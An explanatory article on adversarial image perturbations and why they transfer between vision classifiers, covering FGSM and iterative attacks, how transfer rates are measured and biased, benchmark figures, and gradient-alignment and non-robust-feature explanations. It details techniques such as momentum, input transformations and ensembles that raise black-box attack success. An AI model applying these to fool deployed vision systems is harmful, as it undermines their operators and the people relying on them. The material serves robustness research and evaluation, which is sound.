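# Why Some Image Failures Transfer Between Vision Models and Others Do Not

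## What is an adversarial image failure, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "school bus". Developers build one by training a neural network on pictures that people have labelled. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and training adjusts the millions of numbers in it, called weights. Good classifiers label most ordinary photographs correctly, but they can fail on a picture that looks ordinary to a person. Researchers can produce such pictures deliberately by taking a photograph that the model classifies correctly and changing its pixels by amounts too small to notice. The result is called an adversarial example or, more plainly, a perturbed image.

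A failure transfers when the altered image also misleads models that were not used to make it. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes this as common even between models with different architectures or training sets, provided that both learned the same task. Someone who cannot look inside a model can therefore search for its errors using another model that they own. How often this works varies widely, and many altered images mislead only one model.

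Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimisation procedure to find tiny changes that made a network misclassify an image, then gave the altered images to other networks. Networks with a different architecture, or trained on a different portion of the data, often misclassified these images too. Random noise caused far fewer errors, even when it was much larger than the optimised changes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered the first explanation of transfer, which is that networks trained on the same task learn similar functions. They also introduced a single-step method for making perturbed images.

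### From pixels to an answer

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so the list has 150,528 entries, each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. The network transforms this list layer by layer, and the numbers at any intermediate layer are the model's representation of the image at that layer. The last layer produces one score per label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score.

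A vision encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into a representation, the numbers that later parts of the model use. CLIP is a widely used public family of vision encoders. Its developers trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that a picture and its caption would receive similar numbers. Encoders are used not only for classification but also in vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text. In a typical VLM, the encoder converts the image into numbers, a small connecting component reshapes them, and a language model uses them and the user's question to write an answer. Developers often start from an existing encoder, so two VLMs with different names may contain the same one.

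Training uses a number called the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculation can be done for the pixels while the weights stay fixed. It then gives 150,528 numbers that show which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss.

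### Perturbing an image within a budget

Researchers limit how much an attack may change each pixel value, because without a limit anyone could turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a gibbon. This limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). A budget of 8/255 allows each value to shift by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write the same budget as 8 rather than 8/255, which can confuse readers who compare papers.

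The single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues spends the whole budget at once. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, sets its two versions side by side:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\big) \qquad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, t)\big) \qquad \text{(targeted)}$$

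Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the perturbed one, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\nabla_x$ its gradient with respect to the pixels. "Sign" keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε. The untargeted version increases the loss for the correct label, and any wrong answer counts as success. The targeted version decreases the loss for a wrong label $t$ chosen beforehand. Values that would fall outside the range 0 to 255 are then set to the nearest limit, a step that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls value-clipping.

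Goodfellow and colleagues explain why so small a change can matter by first treating a model's score as a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Moving every pixel value by ε in its harmful direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. For the 150,528 values above and a budget of 8/255, that is about 4,700 times the size of an average weight. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the score several hundred times less, because most of its effects cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply.

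Other methods take many small steps. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step, recomputed the gradient each time, and clipped the result to stay within the budget. On ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, the one-step untargeted method produced errors on 63% to 69% of images. Repeated steps towards the label the model rated least likely could raise the error rate above 99%. All these error rates were measured on the model that supplied the gradients.

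The optimisation works with fractional pixel values, but image files store whole numbers, and this difference affects later comparisons. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, point out that several studies test the unrounded values, and they recommend saving each perturbed image in a standard format before trying it on another model.

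### Failures without a perturbation

Perturbed images are useful for studying errors because each comes with a control, the original photograph. The model got the original right, and the perturbed version differs from it only by a small, known change. Two other kinds of failure have no such control.

A model may misread an image that nobody has tampered with, such as a photograph taken at an odd angle or a picture from an image generator. There is no earlier version to compare it with, so a person has to judge what the picture shows. If the picture is ambiguous, or the generator drew something other than what its instructions asked for, the error may be in the label. Transfer also has to be measured differently, by comparing the second model's error rate on the first model's failures with its error rate on comparable pictures. If both rates are 20%, the errors on the first model's failures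 are not evidence of transfer.

A VLM's failure depends on both the image and the question. A model might describe a photograph of a clock accurately but give the wrong time when asked for it, and rewording the question may remove the error. Because answers are free text, a person or another model has to judge which ones are wrong. Many VLMs also pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. Before claiming that a failure transfers, a tester should replay it by giving the original model the same image and question again, to see whether it recurs. Researchers have built automated pipelines that search for both kinds of failure, and the same precautions apply to what these pipelines find.

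### Source model, target model and two rates

The source model, also called the surrogate model, is the one on which someone found or optimised a failure. The target model, or victim model, is a different model that is then given the same input. The word "target" is also used for errors. A targeted error is a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, whichever model produces it.

Two measures dominate. The attack success rate is the share of perturbed images on which a model errs. For $N$ images and a target model $g$, Wang and colleagues compute it as

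$$\text{ASR}(g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[g(x_i') \neq y_i\big],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the model is wrong on image $i$ and 0 otherwise. The source model does not appear in this formula at all.

The transfer rate does involve it. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines the rate as a conditional probability. With $f$ as the source model, it is

$$T(f \to g) = P\big[\,g(x') \neq y \;\big|\; f(x) = g(x) = y \ \text{and}\ f(x') \neq y\,\big].$$

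The conditions to the right of the bar limit the count to images that both models classified correctly before perturbation and whose perturbed versions fooled the source. The rate is the share of these perturbed images that also fool the target. For targeted errors, "$= t$" replaces "$\neq y$" for both perturbed outputs, so the target must give the same preselected wrong answer. This is a harder test because the target's other errors do not count.

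Failures can transfer from one model to another at a different rate than in the opposite direction. Goodfellow and colleagues generated perturbed images using an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one, which had been trained on such images to resist them. The ordinary network's images caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained network, while the adversarially trained network's images caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one.

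Any transfer rate should also be reported with the perturbation budget. In experiments with small networks, *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that a perturbation only slightly larger than the minimum needed to fool the source was enough to fool the target too. An attack that stops as soon as it fools the source can therefore have a much lower transfer rate than one that uses its full budget.

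### What the denominator does to the figure

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Two models, a source and a target, both classify 1,000 photographs correctly. Someone uses the source to perturb all 1,000, and the source then misclassifies 900 of them. The target misclassifies 270 of those 900, along with 10 of the 100 perturbed images that the source still classifies correctly.

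| Measure (invented figures) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on the source | 900 / 1,000 | 90% |
| Attack success rate on the target | 280 / 1,000 | 28% |
| Images that fool both models, out of all images | 270 / 1,000 | 27% |
| Transfer rate | 270 / 900 | 30% |

The last three results look interchangeable only because the attack on the source was so strong. If a weaker attack fooled the source on 450 images and the target on 135 of those, the transfer rate would still be 30%, but the share of all images that fool both models would halve to 13.5%. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* objects that this share cannot support a fair comparison between settings because it depends on the strength of the attack and the accuracy of both models.

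Suppose we now put back 200 photographs that the source classifies correctly and the target does not. The perturbation fools the source on 180 of them, and the target still misclassifies all 200, so the perturbation has caused no additional errors in the target. Yet the apparent transfer rate becomes 450 out of 1,080, or 42%, and the attack success rate on the target becomes 480 out of 1,200, or 40%.

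Real models make enough ordinary errors to inflate an attack's success rate when it is counted over all images. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, one adversarially trained network misclassified 26.5% of ImageNet photographs after a one-step perturbation with a budget of 2 pixel steps. Counted over all images, that is a 26.5% success rate, but the network also misclassified 22.4% of the same photographs when they were unaltered.

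The benchmark by Wang and colleagues may show the same effect. They perturbed 1,000 images on one source model using 27 related untargeted methods. Success rates ranged from 36.5% to 95.3% against an ordinary target network, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% against an adversarially trained one. Most targeted methods scored close to zero on the adversarially trained network. This pattern would appear if that network misclassified about 40% of the images even without perturbation, because those errors would seldom match the wrong label chosen in advance for a targeted attack. This explanation is an inference from the results, and the success-rate formula doesn't rule it out.

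How often two models seem to make the same mistake also depends on which images are counted. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed images to fool a deep network, then gave them to a much simpler classifier. The simple classifier chose the same wrong label as the deep network on 54.6% of all the images that had fooled the deep network, and on 84.6% of the images that both models got wrong. Dividing the first number by the second implies that about 65% of the images fooled the simple classifier. For a third model, a radial basis function network, which gives confident answers only near points it has learned, the two figures were 16.0% and 54.3%, which implies that about 29% of the images fooled it. The lower figure in each pair depends on both how often the model errs and how often its errors match the deep network's.

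The choice of source images can skew a measured transfer rate even when the counting is careful. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), 9,615 source images, about half of the set, changed label on at least one model under unoptimised noise. Attacks on these fragile images also transferred between models at unusually high rates, so a study that uses many of them will report more transfer than one that does not. Testing the target with random noise within the same budget is a quick check. In the invented example, if noise alone made the target misread 45 of the 900 images that fooled the source, then 5 of the 30 percentage points could be explained without the source model.

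## How often does an image perturbed to fool one classifier also fool another?

Published transfer rates range from less than 1% to more than 98%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers made the images and counted the errors, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the set-up. The widest comparison under one set of conditions is the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which covers about a hundred untargeted methods and a smaller group of targeted ones.

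The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, and each method could change every pixel value by at most 16/255. In most of the tests the source model was ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, meaning one that slides small filters across the image. Twelve other models then classified the same perturbed images. Three are also convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3). Four are vision transformers or close relatives (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), which cut the image into patches and weigh the patches against one another. The last five have a defence. One is adversarially trained, one takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, and three are designed to clean the image before classifying it.

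The plain iterative method takes ten small steps, following ResNet-50's gradient each time. It fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, VGG-16 on 36.5% and ViT on 7.5%. The one-step method fools ResNet-50 on only 49.2% of the images but transfers better, fooling VGG-16 on 54.6% and ViT on 11.9%.

| Method, with ResNet-50 as source | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | Mean without ResNet-50 |
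|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 40.0 | 28.7 |
| Ten steps, plain | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 39.7 | 21.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 33.1 |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 41.9 | 48.8 |
| GRA | 97.5 | 84.6 | 81.9 | 46.3 | 70.9 | 49.7 | 65.4 |
| Momentum, random resizing and padding | 98.7 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 45.6 |
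| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 60.9 | 90.4 |

All figures are attack success rates in per cent, and the last column is the mean over the twelve models other than ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues include ResNet-50, the source model, in their published averages, which favours methods that do well on it. Those averages are 30.3% for the one-step method and 27.7% for the plain iterative one, a gap of less than 3 points. Without ResNet-50, the gap is 7 points.

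These success rates cover all images, so they aren't strictly transfer rates, and the benchmark doesn't list which images fooled both models. The one-step images fooled ResNet-50, the source model, on 492 photographs and ViT on 119, so at most 119 of those 492 (24%) fooled both. For the plain iterative method, the upper bound is about 7.5%.

### What raises the rate

Wang and colleagues attribute the plain iterative method's poor transfer to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation becomes tailored to ResNet-50 and works on few other networks. Most later methods try to make the gradient less specific to one network.

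Momentum does this by keeping a running total of past gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x'_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x'_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = x'_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1}),$$

where $\mu$ sets how much of the old total survives and $\alpha$ is the step size. After each step the method clips the image back into the budget. Because each step follows the accumulated direction, one unusual gradient cannot change the course by much. Momentum alone lifts the rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9% and roughly doubles it on ViT.

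Gradient averaging combines gradients calculated at several points close to the current image. One version, variance tuning, fools ViT on 31.9% of images. GRA also limits changes to pixels whose direction of change keeps flipping between steps. It reaches 46.3% on ViT, with a published average of 67.9%. The best method in this group, MEF, optimizes for a perturbation that keeps the loss high throughout its neighbourhood. It fools ViT on 68.4% of images.

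Input transformation alters the image before each gradient calculation, for example by resizing it and padding the border, or by cutting it into blocks and shuffling them. Adding resizing and padding to momentum raises the share of images that fool ViT from 14.5% to 27.5%. OPS, which combines many transformations with random noise, has the highest average in the benchmark. It fools ViT on 90.6% of images, twelve times the rate of the plain method at the same budget. Methods like these need more computation because they calculate gradients for many copies of the image at each step, and Wang and colleagues ask future studies to report how much they use.

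An ensemble attack raises the loss of several source models at once. Wang and colleagues attacked an average of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, and the images fooled ViT 32.2% of the time, compared with 14.5% for momentum on ResNet-50 alone. Across the nine models outside the ensemble, the mean rate rose from 27.7% to 52.2%. The published averages for ensembles need the same care as the others, because four of the thirteen models they cover are sources.

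Restricting an attack can also make it transfer. Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, optimised a single 3×3 image filter and applied it to every picture. Such a filter has only nine numbers, so it can encode little about the details of one model, and they found that their filters transferred well between VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. The filters changed the predicted label on 30% to 80% of images, depending on the network. But the perturbations may be larger than in the benchmark, because they kept the signal-to-noise ratio above 20 decibels, which permits a typical change of about 25/255 per pixel value.

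### Targeted errors

Getting a second model to give one particular wrong label is much harder than getting it to give any wrong label, even though the benchmark allows 300 steps for the targeted attack instead of ten. One targeted method, SU, produced the chosen label on every image with ResNet-50, but on only 6.2% with VGG-16 and 0.9% with ViT. Untargeted images from BSR, a method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of photographs and ViT on 54.3%. When Wang and colleagues aimed BSR at a chosen label, VGG-16 gave that label on only 27.2% and ViT on 4.4%.

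Perturbing an image against several networks at once does not reliably make it fool other models. With simple averaging over the source networks, ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 gave the attacker's chosen label on about 99% of images, but ViT gave it on none of the 1,000.

Some methods do much better. Wang and colleagues name the Everywhere Attack, which plants evidence for the chosen label in many regions of the image, as the best of the targeted input transformations, with an average of 41.3%. But in their table, L2T, an untargeted method that learns which transformations to combine, averages 56.6% when aimed at a chosen label, with 80.5% on VGG-16 and 41.5% on ViT. Rates on the adversarially trained model are almost always 0.0% to 0.3%, except for OPS, which reaches 45.2%.

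### Why the adversarially trained model stays near 40%

Attack improvements that greatly change the results on other models have little effect on the adversarially trained model. Momentum adds 21 points on VGG-16 but less than 1 point on this model. Dozens of methods, including some very weak ones, score between 39% and 42% on it, and the lowest figure in the untargeted tables is 38.4%.

Ordinary errors, the explanation suggested earlier, would account for both this flat row and the near-zero targeted results. The photographs are not inherently hard to classify, since one of the defended models misclassified as few as 1.4% of the images under a weak attack and must have classified nearly all the unaltered photographs correctly. But a high error rate on unaltered photographs is not unusual in an adversarially trained network, as Kurakin and colleagues found with theirs.

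The benchmark does not report each model's error rate on the unperturbed images, which would settle the question. The model may make these errors even without a perturbation, or it may classify most of the photographs correctly but fail on a fixed group of fragile ones under any perturbation of 16/255, whatever its direction. Measuring the error rate under random noise as well would distinguish the two explanations. Ordinary errors seem the more likely cause, but under either explanation, roughly the first 38 points have little to do with ResNet-50.

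Suppose the model gets 38.4% of the images wrong before they are perturbed, and perturbations never correct an error. Among the stronger methods, GRA's score of 49.7% then means that it fooled the model on about 18% of the images the model would otherwise have got right. The figure is about 37% for OPS and about 53% for DRA, which first retrains the source model and scores 70.8%. Adversarial training does protect against transferred images, but less than the similar scores in the 40s suggest.

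A low transfer rate to a defended model is weak evidence that the model is robust. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are. A defence can therefore appear effective merely because the defended model's weaknesses differ from the source model's, and an attacker who can calculate gradients on the defended model may still find those weaknesses easily.

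### Faults in earlier comparisons

The older literature deserves at least as much suspicion as a benchmark that leaves out the error rate on unperturbed images. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) re-ran 23 attacks against 11 defences and found that earlier studies had often compared results that were not comparable.

Some of the apparent progress in making perturbations transfer came from extra computation, most clearly among methods that transform the input image. DI, a 2019 method that randomly resizes and pads the image, calculates its gradient on one altered copy per step. Several later methods use multiple copies per step, and their developers compared them with single-copy DI. When Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of copies, DI outperformed all the later ones they tested.

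The 2026 benchmark partly supports the finding of Zhao and colleagues. A version of DI that averages several resized copies reaches a published average of 68.1%, ahead of later or more elaborate methods such as Admix, at 56.6%. But a handful of newer methods beat it, including BSR (74.0%) and OPS (91.2%), so the finding holds for the methods of its time but not for the whole field. Wang and colleagues also found that several newer gradient methods score below variance tuning, and one of them, AI-FGTM, scores below plain momentum.

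Zhao and colleagues found that running a momentum-type attack for more steps can lower its transfer, so a study that fixes the number of steps may measure one method at its peak and another past it. They recommend plotting transfer against the number of steps. They also argue that a shared budget doesn't guarantee that two attacks are equally hard to see. Under the same per-pixel limit, nearly all the transfer methods they tested changed the images more visibly than the plain iterative attack did, according to five measures of image difference.

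Testing a narrow range of target models can also mislead. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, argue that most studies had tested transfer only between convolutional networks, which share many design features. They tried 12 attacks on 18 models of four types, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven of their source models classified correctly. They counted only images that fooled their source model. With a plain iterative attack on ResNet-50, 49% of these images also fooled DenseNet-121, a similar convolutional network, but only 2.3% fooled ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer. No image fooled every model.

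That 2.3% is less than a third of the 7.5% for ViT in the 2026 benchmark, at the same budget. Several things could explain the gap. The two tests used different numbers of steps (40 against 10) and possibly different networks, and the 7.5% includes images that ViT misclassifies even without a perturbation.

Which method transfers better also depends on the target model. Yu, Gu and colleagues found that LinBP, which alters how gradients flow back through ResNet-50, transferred to VGG-16 91.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% for a rival method called SGM. On ViT-B/16, SGM transferred better, at 13.4% compared with 9.5% for LinBP.

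### Medical scans and satellite images

Two studies from 2026 measured transfer on images other than everyday photographs and reached opposite results. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven classifiers on four sets of medical images: tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. The mean success rate was 91.1% to 93.4% between different vision transformers and 72.0% to 82.4% between different convolutional networks. The study did not test transfer between the two families.

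Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, studied six models that compare two aerial or satellite images of the same place, taken at different times. The models mark which pixels changed and what kind of land was there before and after. Perturbing both images to fool one model cut that model's score by 85% to 90%. The same perturbed images cut other models' scores by 4.43% on average and 26.59% at most.

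| | Wang and colleagues | Curl and colleagues | Yu, Xu and Ghamisi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 16/255 | 2/255 to 32/255 | 2/255 |
| Model pairs | ResNet-50 to 12 others, in the main tests | Within one family only | All pairs of six models |
| What the rate measures | Wrong answers among all images | Wrong answers among all images | Relative fall in a score |
| Errors on unperturbed images | Included | Included | Removed |
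| Cross-model rate | 5.9% to 42.3% (plain iterative attack) | 72.0% to 93.4% (mean of seven methods) | 0.5% to 26.6% (plain iterative attack) |

The medical figures are probably weak evidence about transfer. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet without training them further on the medical images, so the networks had not learned to tell one tissue type from another. A classifier guessing evenly among the labels would be wrong on about 89% of the tissue slides (nine labels), 86% of the skin images (seven) and 80% of the retina images (five). The reported success rates are close to these, and the study gives no error rate for unperturbed images.

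Its other results fit the same reading. When Curl and colleagues raised the perturbation budget sixteenfold, the success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% across convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% across transformers. They take this as evidence that attack success is unrelated to perturbation size, but errors the models made before any perturbation would explain it more simply. The perturbations did have some effect, since success on the source model was higher, at 93% to 94% for convolutional networks. One method, an ensemble, also did better across models, at 92.3% against about 81% for each of the others. But it combined the gradients of all the surrogate models in a family, which would seem to include the target, and in that case its result isn't transfer.

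The remote-sensing study has the opposite bias, if any. It uses the F-score, which combines the share of real changes a model finds with the share of its reported changes that are real. Dividing the fall in F-score by the model's score on clean images removes the effect of ordinary errors. Small random noise lowered the score by at most 0.05%. Shifting each image by up to one pixel lowered it by 1.4% to 3.2%, so the average transferred perturbation lowered the score only slightly more than a small misalignment would.

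The budget was also an eighth of the benchmark's, and the attack was the plain iterative kind that transfers worst on ImageNet. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi did not try momentum, input transformations or ensembles, and they warn against taking their low average as evidence that a model is secure against an attacker without access to it.

### The direction of transfer

A single transfer rate for a pair of models can hide a large difference between the two directions. In tests by Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2.34% of the images that fooled ResNet-50 after a plain iterative attack also fooled ViT-B/16. In the other direction, the rate was 10.20%, more than four times as high. Adding random resizing and padding to the attack raised the rates to 7.12% from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 and 36.66% from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50. Both models had classified all the original photographs correctly, so ordinary errors don't affect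 the comparison.

The 2026 benchmark also suggests this pattern, but the comparison is less clean because Wang and colleagues ran different methods on the two kinds of source. Among methods that adapt the attack to the source's architecture, those that started from ResNet-50 or a retrained substitute had a median success rate of 26% on ViT, while those that started from a vision transformer had a median of 50% on ResNet-50.

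The medical matrix for convolutional networks is also lopsided. Inception-v3 failed on 81.2% to 82.4% of images made on the other networks, and ResNet-50 on 72.0% to 73.5%. Each target's rate hardly changes with the source, as one would expect if the target would have made most of these errors anyway. Curl and colleagues instead conclude that the networks learn different features.

The remote-sensing matrix does not have that problem, and it is also asymmetric. Images made on CPGNet lowered BGSNet's score by 26.59%, while images made on BGSNet lowered CPGNet's by 12.76%. The two models share a type of encoder, which may be why they top the table in both directions. Other pairs are nearly symmetric. Between ChangeMamba and FoBa, two models built on a newer kind of network called a state-space model, scores fell by 10.34% in one direction and 11.54% in the other.

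## Why would two differently trained networks make the same mistake?

An image optimised to fool one network fools a separately trained network far more often than random noise does, even though the two start from different random weights, end with different ones, and may differ in design. A short calculation gives part of the reason and also shows why transfer between the same two models can be strong in one direction and weak in the other.

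### One perturbation, two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, compare the gradients of two models at the same unperturbed image $x$. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the source model's loss with respect to the pixels, and $g_t$ for the target's. If the pixels change by a small amount $\delta$, the target's loss rises by roughly the dot product of $\delta$ and $g_t$, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results:

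$$\ell_t(x+\delta) - \ell_t(x) \approx \delta \cdot g_t$$

Suppose the attacker may choose any $\delta$ whose length is at most ε, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The source's loss rises fastest if $\delta$ points along $g_s$ and uses the full length, so $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_s / \lVert g_s \rVert$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$\Delta \ell_t \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s \rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta,$$

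where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. An attacker with full access to the target could raise its loss by $\varepsilon \lVert g_t \rVert$, so the cosine is the share of that effect that survives the transfer. The length of the source's gradient cancels out.

Suppose an image has only three pixel values and the source model's gradient is (2, 1, −2), which has length 3. Scaling the gradient to length ε = 0.3 gives the perturbation (0.2, 0.1, −0.2).

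| Model (invented figures) | Gradient | Length | Cosine with source | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (2, 1, −2) | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Target A | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 0.89 | 0.8 |
| Target B | (2, −2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Target C | (7, −4, −4) | 9 | 0.67 | 1.8 |

Target B is as sensitive as A, but the perturbation leaves its loss unchanged. Target C's gradient is less aligned with the source's than A's is, but it is three times as long as the source's, so C's loss rises by 1.8, twice as much as the source's own. If C is the source instead, its perturbation raises the first model's loss by only 0.3 × 3 × 0.67, or 0.6. The angle between the two gradients is the same in both directions, so the difference comes entirely from their lengths.

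Most tests on photographs limit how much each pixel can change. Under that limit, the target's loss changes instead by $\varepsilon \sum_i \text{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i}$. With a limit of 0.2, the perturbation in the example becomes (0.2, 0.2, −0.2). An attacker using A's own gradient would have made the same perturbation, even though the two gradients aren't parallel. B's loss now falls by 0.2.

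For an image with 150,528 pixel values, two unrelated gradients would be almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. Even a cosine of 0.1 is nearly forty times what chance would give. If an attack has a much larger perturbation budget than it needs to fool the source, it may still fool the target with a tenth of the effect.

The calculation treats the loss as linear, so it works best for small changes and smooth models. The target's prediction also changes only if the loss rises enough to put another label ahead, and how much is enough depends on the image.

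### Testing the calculation

Demontis and colleagues tested the role of gradient alignment in transfer using classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the source and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images and tried several kinds of model, from weighted sums to small neural networks. Pairs with better-aligned gradients produced more similar perturbations, and the source's perturbations did more damage to the target relative to a direct attack on it. An experiment on Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app, gave the same general result.

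Demontis and colleagues trained a simple and a complex version of each kind of classifier, using a penalty during training to keep the simple one smooth. The simple versions were harder to fool directly, but perturbations made on them transferred better on average, even when they had seen only a fifth of the training data. Their shorter gradients can't be the reason, because the length of the source gradient cancels out when the perturbation is scaled to a fixed size. Demontis and colleagues point to stability. If a model's loss changes a lot when someone retrains it on a fresh sample of the same data, a perturbation made on that model may rely on a quirk of one training run.

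*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that perturbed images made on a large network transferred less well than those made on a small one, provided both networks were accurate. It also reports that local roughness in the source network's loss reduced transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports that when a source model was trained further to bring its outputs closer to another model's, its loss became flatter and its perturbed images transferred better.

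The early advice to choose a small, simple source model matters less now because the stronger methods in the 2026 benchmark average gradients, which plausibly has a similar effect to smoothing the source model itself.

### Many harmful directions

The gradient is the direction that raises the loss fastest, but any direction with a positive dot product with the gradient also raises it. When large perturbations are allowed, many of these directions cause an error. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* reports that harmful perturbations fill a connected region with about 25 dimensions, so about 25 mutually perpendicular directions all lead to errors.

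If $k$ perpendicular directions all have the same cosine $c$ with the gradient, then $kc^2$ cannot exceed 1. With 25 directions, $c$ is at most 0.2, so moving along any one of them raises the loss at most a fifth as fast as moving along the gradient. For all 25 to cause mistakes, the model must fail when the loss rises by at most a fifth of what an equal step along the gradient would produce, at least where the loss is approximately linear.

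The same work found that two models share a significant fraction of their harmful regions, and that larger regions are more likely to overlap. The boundaries where the two models switch from one label to another were also close together in every kind of direction tested, including harmless ones. Mistakes therefore transfer partly because the models learn similar boundaries.

It also describes cases where mistakes did not transfer. In one, the researchers marked images of handwritten digits with an artificial pattern that a classifier can use only by combining pixels. Some perturbed images fooled a model that computes a weighted sum of the pixels, while others fooled only a model that also multiplies pixel values. Two models can learn different cues for the same task.

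### Fragile patterns in the data

In very simple models, gradients can align because the models learn similar weights from similar data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows this with two logistic regressions, which classify by a weighted sum of the pixels. Trained on different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s, they end up with similar weights. The gradient in such a model is a multiple of the weights, so the gradients align too.

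Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the same argument for deep networks in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training pictures contain what they call non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that people can't interpret and a tiny change can destroy or reverse. Using these features improves accuracy, so a network trained only for accuracy is likely to learn them. Two networks trained on similar data will often learn the same ones, and an attack that alters those shared features will mislead both.

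Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment:

1. Take a set of training pictures and an ordinary trained network. For each picture, choose a label at random.
2. Perturb the picture until the network gives that label, then record the label as if it were correct. A picture that still looks like a dog might now carry the label "truck".
3. Train a new network on these mislabelled pictures alone.
4. Test the new network on ordinary, unperturbed pictures with their correct labels.

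A person would see no relation between the pictures in the new training set and their labels. Yet the new network labels ordinary pictures much better than chance. It can only have learned this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of trucks. In a second version of the experiment, the visible content of each picture consistently pointed towards a wrong answer, and networks still learned the fragile patterns.

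The experiment shows that some perturbations carry real patterns, but not that all of them do. In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran made perturbed images that fooled one network but not another with the same design and training data, which suggests that these perturbations had nothing to do with the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes up this objection and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbed images that don't directly use fragile patterns. There would be no reason to expect such images to transfer.

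### The same wrong label, or a different one

If a perturbation adds a pattern that two models have both learned to associate with "truck", both should label the image "truck". Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They counted only images that both models classified correctly before perturbation and that the source model, the one used to create the perturbation, misclassified afterward. The target model could then give the correct label, the source's wrong label, or a different wrong label.

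The experiments used three collections of small images, each with ten possible labels. When the target network made an error, it usually gave the same wrong label as the source network. A random choice among the nine wrong labels would match the source's only 11% of the time. Targets that made more errors also repeated the source's error more often, with a correlation above 0.99 across targets.

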